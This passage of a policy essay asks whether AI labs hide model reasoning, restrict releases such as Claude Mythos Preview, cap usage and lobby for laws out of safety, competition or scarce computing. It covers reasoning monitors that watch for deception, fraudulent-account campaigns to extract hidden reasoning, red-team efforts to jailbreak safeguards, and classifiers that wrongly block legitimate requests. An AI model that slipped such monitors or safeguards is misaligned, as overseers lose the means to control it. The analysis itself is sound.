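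New reasons for an old restriction are somewhat suspicious. Reckitt, for example, began warning about the danger of Suboxone tablets just before generics arrived. Unlike that danger, the danger of revealing a model's reasoning has grown, because models have become far better at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI may have hidden the reasoning mainly for commercial reasons in 2024 and have a good safety reason to keep hiding it now.

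Like Anthropic's worry about careless developers in the Fable 5 case, the argument doesn't justify withholding reasoning from a competitor with equally good safeguards.

### What changed after DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek showed R1's full reasoning to everyone, and users loved it. The feature's popularity should have made no difference to OpenAI if it had hidden o1's reasoning only to protect monitoring, but if the decision was partly commercial, OpenAI would have had to weigh the risk of copying against the risk of losing customers.

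OpenAI responded within weeks. On January 31, 2025, its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, told users on Reddit that it would show more of the reasoning. He said showing all of it would let competitors distill the model, and OpenAI was looking for a balance. In February, OpenAI began showing longer summaries. This is fairly strong evidence that competition influenced how much OpenAI revealed. But it never published the raw text, so monitoring may have mattered too.

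| Lab | Before R1 | In the months after R1 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summaries in ChatGPT, nothing for developers | Longer summaries, and summaries for developers who passed an identity check | Summaries |
| Google | Full reasoning of an experimental Gemini model | Summaries from May 2025 | Summaries |
| Anthropic | No reasoning model | Full reasoning from February 2025, then summaries of the longest reasoning from May | Summaries |

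The identity check, which OpenAI added in April 2025, required an organization to verify itself with a government ID before it could use some advanced models or receive reasoning summaries through the API. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use. That is a reasonable explanation for checking who uses a powerful model, but a less reasonable one for checking who receives summaries, because OpenAI had already trained the model that writes them to leave out disallowed content. In its tests, only 0.06% of cases had such content in the summary but not in the answer. A concern about copying is a better fit, because an ID requirement makes it easier to trace people who collect summaries in bulk.

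Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, weakens OpenAI's original argument because it shows that a lab could leave reasoning largely untrained and still publish most of it. Anthropic had not given the model's reasoning its usual character training, and warned that it could contain wrong or half-baked thoughts. But it showed users the text and encrypted only passages that might be dangerous, such as those about weapons. Anthropic thought showing the reasoning would help users check answers and help researchers study the model.

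Three months later, Anthropic began summarizing the longest reasoning, a change it said affected about 5% of cases. Developers who needed the full text could ask its sales staff for access. In June 2025, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* still rated Anthropic's policy the most open among the American labs. By mid-2026 Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, no longer displayed raw reasoning.

Google's change is harder to interpret. Google presented the summaries as a clearer format, and developers complained that they could no longer see where a prompt had gone wrong. A lab that only wanted to make reasoning easier to read could have offered both versions. But R1 had just shown how much a student model gains from reasoning text, which gave labs a reason to hide it whether they were worried about competitors or unsafe copies.

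### Accusations and the government's response

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Earlier that month OpenAI had told a congressional committee that people connected with DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects responded to Anthropic's accusation by asking how much Chinese models actually gain from distillation, which can't be determined from a count of exchanges.

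Anthropic's account suggests that reasoning was only part of what the companies wanted. Anthropic reported that MiniMax, which was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, was after Claude's skill at coding and using tools. Much of that skill is visible in the code Claude writes and the actions it takes. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase, after Anthropic had begun hiding some of it. In September, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped another attempt, begun in July, to extract hidden reasoning.

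The US government has since taken the labs' side. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. Most of the American models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek came out after R1's first release, so they can only have contributed to later versions. The older ones were versions of GPT-4, which had no hidden reasoning, and o1 is not on the list. If the list is complete, OpenAI kept o1's reasoning from DeepSeek, but DeepSeek still released a strong reasoning model four months after o1.

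The agencies also advised labs to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. If a lab suspected the wrong customer, this would have the same problem as Fable 5's hidden limit.

Congress has moved more slowly. Existing law fits poorly because prosecutors can hardly reach people in China, and a company suing over trade secrets would struggle to prove that particular outputs produced a rival's abilities. By July 2026, the House had passed a bill to punish distillation with export controls and sanctions, and a White House memorandum had called foreign distillation a national security threat, according to 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026). Hansen was still urging the government to enact the bill in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). As of mid-October, the administration had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation,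 as Zhou noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain its models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Another bill, introduced in October, would have a federal standards agency define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance against them. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, interviewed Pat Harrigan, a sponsor, who mostly worried that China could copy American models for 5% to 10% of the cost. His co-sponsor, George Whitesides, said that each month without copying was a month to build safeguards. Their support is weak evidence that safety motivates the bill, because a government that wanted only to protect American industry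 would back the same measures.

### A policy chosen only for safety

A lab motivated only by safety would still hide some of its models' reasoning. It would monitor the reasoning, publish what it finds, and avoid training the reasoning to look acceptable. It would probably show the public filtered summaries, and it would try hard to keep the raw reasoning of its most capable models from anyone likely to build a copy without safeguards.

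The same lab would routinely give raw reasoning to outside evaluators. It would also test whether its summaries leave out signs of trouble, and let others check. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* pointed out in 2025 that outsiders had no tools for this, and proposed graded access for businesses with critical uses, safety researchers and regulators.

The labs follow the first part of this policy fairly well. OpenAI lists monitoring of reasoning among its layers of protection, alongside safety training and testing. The labs are less consistent about outside access. OpenAI has shared raw reasoning with evaluators for particular projects, which is better than in 2024, but it can still refuse future requests. Anthropic's "employee-like access" for METR, SecureBio and Accenture presumably includes reasoning. It is unclear how much of Gemini's reasoning Google shows its outside testers.

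The labs' actual policies differ most from one chosen for safety in how they treat paying developers. O'Shei argues that these developers need to see the reasoning to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong, before it does something destructive. The lab's own monitor is a poor substitute, because it checks for things like deception and misuse and may miss that an agent is about to delete the wrong customer's files. The new defenses have also created problems for honest users. OpenAI's API now discards a model's earlier reasoning if the developer edits a message that came before it. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but Anthropic can still charge for a legitimate request that they block, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

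A milder option would be to give vetted businesses a limited amount of raw reasoning, under a contract that forbids training on it. Finding out why an agent failed might take 1,000 examples a month, while DeepSeek used about 800,000 to train its student model. The limit would only work with strict vetting, because 24,000 fraudulent accounts with 1,000 examples each could collect 24 million a month. A lab could start with a few hundred established companies, after checking their identities in person, and watch for leaks. Anthropic offered something similar through its sales staff in 2025. A lab that thinks this has become too dangerous could publish its estimate of how much the access would help a copier, and compare that with the accidents its customers could prevent.

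## Restricted releases and usage limits

Labs also vet customers for access to entire models, and sometimes turn almost everyone away. A lab may do this because the model is dangerous or because the lab wants an advantage over its rivals. It may also have too few chips to serve everyone, which alone would require a waiting list.

The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Safety | Competition | Scarce computing capacity |
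|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | People who can reduce the danger, including rivals and those who can't pay | Customers and partners the lab wants to keep, but not rivals | Whoever pays most for each hour of computing |
| Price | Low or free for defenders | High while nobody else sells an equivalent | High, then lower as the model gets cheaper to run |
| What triggers the limit | The topic of a request, or doubts about the customer | Use of a competing product | The amount of use |
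| When the lab lifts it | When safeguards work or defenders have had time to prepare | When a rival catches up | When more chips arrive |

How a lab responds to a rival's progress is weaker evidence of its motive than the table suggests. When a rival releases an equally capable model, a lab that wants customers will lift its limit, but a lab that fears misuse may do so too, because attackers can then use the rival's model.

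### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Nolan (2026) points out in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that Dario Amodei still worked at OpenAI then.

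Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a survey found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from a version half the size. Two graduate students had meanwhile built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing, so OpenAI could not have kept the ability to itself for long.

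The lack of misuse during GPT-2's staged release is weak evidence that the full model was harmless, because OpenAI withheld it for most of that period. This weakens the common claim that GPT-2 was a false alarm. A shortage of computing power can't explain the delay, since anyone who downloaded GPT-2 would run it on their own computer. OpenAI also wasn't selling access to its models yet. Its main private gain from the delay was a lot of publicity.

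### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Seven years later, Amodei's company, Anthropic, withheld a model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic said it had no plans to release the model generally because it first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

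An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, written for Anthropic by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), gives the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for its limited release. So whether the restriction fits the danger depends mostly on how well the model writes exploits.

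The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model soon after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also had it try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and the test had no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

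Skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt. It argues that the case for the restriction fails if older models could do largely the same things. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding flaws and writing exploits.

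The best public review of the evidence is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and the standard version of GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. According to Epoch AI, others had found the two models about equal because some tested an early version of Mythos Preview and some used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

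Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 major organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and defenders may have found more flaws only because they searched more. The earlier Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had already found over 500 flaws, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. In the heavily checked software curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

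The restriction therefore fits the danger fairly well, because the model improved most clearly at the skill that worried Anthropic most. It would have fit poorly if the model had only become better at finding flaws, since defenders need that skill at least as much as attackers do.

### Who got access

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. It required all of them to use the model for defensive work.

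Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. Most also supply it with computing power, and Broadcom helps make the chips it uses. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Amazon agreed that same month to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

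This overlap is weak evidence of favoritism. The same companies make the operating systems, browsers, chips and cloud services that most people depend on, so a lab that cared only about safety would have admitted nearly all of them. Google's models compete directly with Claude, so a lab trying to hold off rivals would have had a reason to exclude Google. But Google is also an investor and supplier, so Anthropic had commercial reasons to include it.

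Knowing whom Anthropic refused would be more informative. Admitting a major customer while rejecting a more important but less profitable software project would be strong evidence against a safety motive. Anthropic did donate $4 million to open-source security organizations and invite volunteer maintainers to apply, which suggests it wasn't choosing only by ability to pay.

Anthropic's choice of partners could harm competition in another industry, even if Anthropic did not intend it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their smaller competitors could not use Mythos. Palo Alto told Axios that it had found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. AI Directory notes in its summary of a Financial Times article that firms whose products are "Mythos-vetted" may gain an edge. Anthropic also benefits from these relationships.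 Paulo Shakarian, a professor at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the project "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world."

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is based on danger, and outsiders could check it if Anthropic published the list and its estimates.

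### Whether capacity explains the limit

Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, describes a growing suspicion that Anthropic imposed the restriction because it couldn't handle the extra demand. Anthropic said the restriction was purely about safety.

The word "purely" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own draft announcement, which leaked in March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, found that the draft gave two reasons for caution. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start on attackers, and it described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos with dramatically higher scores*, Anthropic planned to make the model "much more efficient before any general release."

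The price supports this. Once partners had used up their free credits, Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. *Release tension* infers that the model needed far more computing power to run, and that a closed program let Anthropic add customers only when it had capacity for them. The high price could also reflect the lack of an equivalent elsewhere, so it's consistent with a competitive motive too.

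The US government worried about capacity as well. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that in late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. Officials cited security, but they also feared that more users would slow the government's own access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names the AI adviser David Sacks among those who thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

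Both sides could be right, because serving another 70 companies takes far less capacity than serving the public. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $30 billion, so the $100 million it set aside in free usage equaled little more than a day's sales. A general release might have needed many times as much usage.

But a shortage of chips doesn't explain the whole restriction. A company with too little capacity can raise its price or limit how much each customer uses. It doesn't need to turn away a video game studio that would pay $125 per million tokens, or require customers to do only defensive work.

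The chip shortage matters more for judging how much Anthropic sacrificed. Amodei has said that withholding the model hurt the company commercially. Suppose Anthropic could have sold $500 million of Mythos Preview, but only by using chips that were already earning $450 million from Opus. Withholding Mythos would then have cost it just $50 million. A lab that is short of chips gives up less revenue by withholding a model, so the decision is weaker evidence of sincerity than the missed sales suggest.

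Some people with no stake in Anthropic still found the limit reasonable. Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a fair trade-off. Ben Thompson of Stratechery, though sympathetic to the cynics, could also accept that the cautious rollout was justified.

### The wider release in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). An Anthropic executive told Fortune that the timing was due to greater confidence in the safeguards.

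But only a week before the release, Anthropic had written that it hadn't yet built safeguards strong enough for this, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It can't have done all the work in that week. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, so the earlier statement was probably out of date or overly cautious. But Anthropic was also about to go public, which gave it a strong reason to decide that its safeguards were good enough.

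The tests suggest the safeguards were at least fairly good. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to bypass them without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. But AISI had made progress toward one in a short test.

The release date is weak evidence of motive because the changes predicted by the three explanations came at about the same time. Anthropic had improved its safeguards, OpenAI had come closer to matching Mythos, and Anthropic had signed a deal with SpaceX in May for more computing power. InterCapital puts the price of that deal at $1.25 billion a month. Fable 5 also cost 60% less than Mythos Preview, which suggests that it was cheaper to run.

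The limits Anthropic kept are more informative. Fable 5's fallbacks covered particular topics, including most of biology and chemistry, and fewer than 5% of sessions triggered one. A shortage of chips can't explain limits that depend on the topic. Competition could explain the limit on distillation and the hidden one on AI development, but hardly the one on hacking. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* made a similar distinction, accepting the split between a restricted and a public model but objecting to Anthropic's limits on building competing AI.

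From June 12 to June 30, access depended mostly on the US government, so the restrictions in those weeks are evidence about the government's priorities rather than Anthropic's. The government ordered Anthropic to keep both new models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off everyone because it couldn't check nationalities quickly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could do what had alarmed officials. The order was also poorly matched to the danger, since Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview, which lacked Fable's safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*), while the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off. On June 26 the government cleared Mythos 5 for some American companies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US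 releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

### OpenAI's vetted access for security work

OpenAI took a different approach to the same danger. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, in which its models refuse fewer requests from security professionals who verify their identity. It later added model versions for security work, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, and gave the least restricted access only to vetted researchers, governments and companies, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes. Everyone else could use the standard GPT-5.5 with its safeguards.

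This was less restrictive than Project Glasswing, because an individual researcher could apply instead of waiting for an invitation. But Anthropic may not have been able to do the same safely in April, since Mythos Preview was further ahead at writing exploits. By October, Anthropic had largely adopted OpenAI's method. It expanded its own verification program to three levels of access, open to applications, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

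Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI ended up with similar rules, even though Anthropic began with the stronger model and fewer chips. That suggests a shared cause, such as the danger the models pose. The cause could also be government pressure, which limited OpenAI's release of Sol in June, or commercial interest, since both companies gain when security teams come to depend on their models.

### Quotas, price tiers and outside tools

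Most limits that customers run into are unrelated to hacking. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits for subscribers because some were running its coding tool, Claude Code, around the clock and others were sharing or reselling accounts. In April 2026 some people found that the $20 plan no longer included Claude Code. After a backlash, Anthropic called this a limited test, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026).

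Anthropic was also restricting outside programs that ran on Claude subscriptions. In January 2026 it blocked coding tools such as OpenCode from using the subscriptions, and in April it stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the subscriptions weren't designed for how heavily these tools used them and that the company had to manage its capacity. Customers could still run OpenClaw if they paid per token.

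| Limit | Reason Anthropic gave | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly quotas | Capacity, account sharing and resale | Amount of use |
| No outside tools on subscriptions | Technical problems, then capacity | Which program the customer uses |
| Claude Code missing from the $20 plan | A limited test | Price of the plan |
| Fable 5 included in subscriptions only until June 22 | Capacity | Price of the plan and amount of use |
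| Fable 5's fallbacks | Safety | Topic of the request |

Capacity is a believable reason for the quotas. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $200 a month. Of these, 950 use $100 worth of computing each, and 50 run agents all day and use $3,000 worth each. Anthropic would take in $200,000 and spend $245,000. If the 50 heavy users left, it would profit by $95,000. The higher limits that came with the SpaceX deal also fit this explanation.

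The ban on outside tools is harder to explain as a way to save computing power, because Anthropic already had a weekly quota. A subscriber could use up the whole quota in Claude Code but none of it in OpenClaw. Cherny said Anthropic's own tools were more efficient because they reused more of the model's earlier work, but Anthropic could have counted outside use at a higher rate instead of excluding it. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source. He had joined OpenAI by then, so he had an interest too, but OpenAI did let its subscribers use OpenCode. The ban probably served to keep people in Claude Code as well as to save computing power.

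Anthropic gave capacity as the reason, although it could easily have cited safety, since researchers had found serious security problems in OpenClaw. It also attributed Fable 5's subscription terms to capacity and its fallbacks to safety in the same announcement. Anthropic did not use safety as an excuse here or in the Windsurf and OpenAI cut-offs, which makes it odder that it denied capacity played any role in the case of Mythos Preview.

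### Meta stops publishing its best models

In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. He added that publishing the weights of Meta's Llama models didn't undercut the company's revenue, because Meta didn't sell access to models. On July 30, 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

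Zuckerberg gave investors a commercial reason on the same day, saying Meta was wondering whether sharing its largest models mainly helped competitors. Two weeks earlier, the New York Times had reported that Meta's new AI leaders were discussing a switch to closed models after its largest open model, Behemoth, did poorly in internal tests. In December, Bloomberg reported that Meta was working on a model it might sell access to. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights.

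A company has a good safety reason to keep a dangerous model's weights private, because once people have downloaded them, the company can't take them back and anyone can train away the safeguards. But Muse Spark doesn't seem to have been very dangerous, at least for hacking. It scored 0% on a test of complete cyberattacks included in Epoch AI's review, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. The test doesn't cover biology, where open weights could also be a risk.

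The change in Meta's business plan fits the timing better. Zuckerberg had argued a year earlier that openness cost Meta nothing, but that would stop being true once Meta began selling access.

### Mythos Preview and Muse Spark compared

The percentages below are rough judgments of how likely each piece of evidence would be if safety, competition or scarcity were the main reason:

| Evidence | Safety | Competition | Scarcity |
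|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview went to makers of critical software, including Google | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Limits on hacking remained after the wider release | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| The price was five times that of Opus, then fell by 60% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| The public could use Muse Spark, but only through Meta | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| Meta stopped publishing weights as it planned to sell access | 20% | 60% | 30% |
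| Muse Spark scored 0% on the hacking test | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Scarcity gets only 10% as an explanation for Meta's decision not to publish the model's weights, because a company short of computing capacity would have had a reason to publish them and let other people run the model on their own chips.

Multiplying the percentages for Mythos Preview gives 0.108 for safety, 0.027 for competition and 0.012 for scarcity. If the three explanations start out equally likely, dividing each product by their total gives a probability of about 73% that safety is the main reason, 18% that competition is and 8% that scarcity is. The same calculation for Muse Spark gives 86% for competition, 8% for safety and 6% for scarcity.

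These probabilities are too extreme if the pieces of evidence share a cause, but they don't depend heavily on any one estimate. If the chance that a competitive lab would have chosen the same Glasswing partners is raised from 30% to 60%, the probability for safety is still 62%. Leaving out Muse Spark's hacking score, because the model might be dangerous in other ways, still gives 76% for competition.

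Meta could change the second estimate by publishing Muse Spark's weights after replacing it with a better model. Competitors would gain little from an outdated model, so if Meta still kept the weights closed, it would need to name a danger its tests had found.

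## Lobbying and whom the proposed laws would bind

A law usually binds the company that asked for it, whereas a lab that restricts its own model can exempt its own staff. Outsiders can therefore compare a lab's position on a bill with how much the bill would burden that lab and its rivals. If a lab uses safety mainly to hold off rivals, it should support bills that burden them more than itself and oppose the rest. A sincere lab should sometimes support a bill that burdens itself, and should ask for the same things in private as in public.

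US lobbying disclosures list how much a company spent and on what subject, but not which side it took, so letters, leaked drafts and statements to investors are more useful.

### How the labs treated the same laws

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill only with changes, such as dropping a new state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. After the bill's author accepted many of the changes, Dario Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

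*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) says Anthropic publicly opposed the bill. Amodei disagreed in a December 2026 post, reproduced in full in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He wrote that every large company hated the bill and that it never had a chance in its original form. He also wrote that he spent hours a day for several weeks on a compromise, then called the governor to repeat Anthropic's support. The changes would have made the law cheaper for every covered developer, so they don't look like an attempt to raise rivals' costs. But a company that only wanted to lower its own costs would have asked for them too.

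| Law or proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Cautious support after changes | Opposed | Both opposed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules | Neither endorsed it before it passed |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Google signed, Meta refused |
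| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed | Wanted federal law to override state laws | Lobbied for the freeze, according to the Financial Times |
| Massachusetts bill on outside evaluators, 2026 | Supports | Objects | Google objects |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic was the first large AI company to back it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The bill required little change from Anthropic, which already published its safety procedures, as did OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic argued that without the law, labs might disclose less because of competition. Amodei says the company had drafted a stronger version, which the bill's author had to weaken to stop at least one other large company from opposing it.

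Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned in June 2025 that the large fines for technical violations in New York's RAISE Act could hurt smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it didn't cover those companies. A lab that wanted to burden small rivals would be unlikely to raise this concern, although large companies often cite harm to small ones when they dislike a rule. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the final version, which Governor Hochul signed that December.

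The Massachusetts bill would go further by requiring big developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI wrote to lawmakers that they should consider something closer to an Illinois bill. Anthropic had also supported the Illinois bill.

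Anthropic thus wanted more regulation than OpenAI or Google in nearly every case. Its private gain is more likely to be its reputation, which matters when it sells to cautious businesses, than a cost advantage over its rivals. Anthropic may expect to comply more cheaply because it already works with outside evaluators, but so does OpenAI. If the laws were mainly barriers that only wealthy labs could afford, Google, the richest of these companies, should have been their strongest supporter, but it opposed two of them.

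In Europe, OpenAI's public and private positions seemed to diverge. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials to keep general-purpose systems like GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for AI regulation around the world. The positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Altman mostly meant future, more powerful systems. But anyone who had heard only his speeches would have expected OpenAI to lobby for a tougher law. The EU's rules still cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

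Companies also disagree over *preemption*, which means that a federal law overrides state laws. The ten-year freeze that Amodei opposed in 2025 would have set aside state rules without replacing them, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 OpenAI published its own federal plan. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that the plan specified preemption far more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors that were supposed to replace the state laws. A company that wanted relief from state laws more than safety tests would write such a plan. A company sincerely concerned about safety might too, because good tests take years to develop, far longer than it takes to write a paragraph on preemption.

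### Money in the 2026 elections

The labs' leaders and investors also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. The group wants one national set of rules instead of many state ones. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress. Meta committed about $65 million to its own political groups.

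Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Amodei says this kind of funding was meant to counter Leading the Future. The donation was no great financial sacrifice, since it equaled about four hours' revenue at the sales rate Anthropic expected for the second quarter. Anthropic took a larger political risk, and warned investors in its share prospectus, which Lansing quotes, that its positions on regulation could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

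The donation is mainly evidence that Anthropic is consistent, because it supported policies the company defends in public. Brockman's giving is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's calls for safety rules, but he gave his own money, and he could want strict national rules while disliking state ones. The test for Leading the Future's donors is whether they also support a specific federal safety law.

### The thresholds and duties in Anthropic's federal plan

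On June 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a plan for a federal law. The law would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

Researchers estimate a model's training operations as roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^25. Training one with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold costs about $14 million. Many startups could pay that, so most of the exemptions come from the tests for revenue and research spending.

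The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies over both thresholds. Meta almost certainly qualifies, since it reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train a Llama model in 2024 and spends many billions on AI. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic plan set the revenue threshold at about $100 million. Anthropic raised that threshold fivefold when it proposed heavier duties, whereas a company trying to burden startups would lower it.

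Covered companies would have to

- test their models for risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three,
- publish a safety framework, a system card for each significantly more capable model, and a risk report every six months,
- report critical incidents to the government within 15 days,
- hire at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the risk report, and
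- protect their models from theft and test their own security.

The risk reports would have to include any substantially riskier model that a company uses only internally. The law would therefore apply to Anthropic's own research, whereas the hidden limit in Fable 5 applied only to customers.

Fines would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. A fine of 1% of revenue would be about $440 million for Anthropic, at its second-quarter rate, and $5 million for a company at the threshold, so the fines don't favor large labs. Anthropic offered lawmakers several options for blocking dangerous models. An agency might ban a company's further releases until it fixed a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could also require the agency to go through a court.

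Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. He added that the government's power would need safeguards against political favoritism.

One provision would help the covered labs commercially by giving them official channels to tell the government and each other about attempts to distill their models.

### What happens to a challenger

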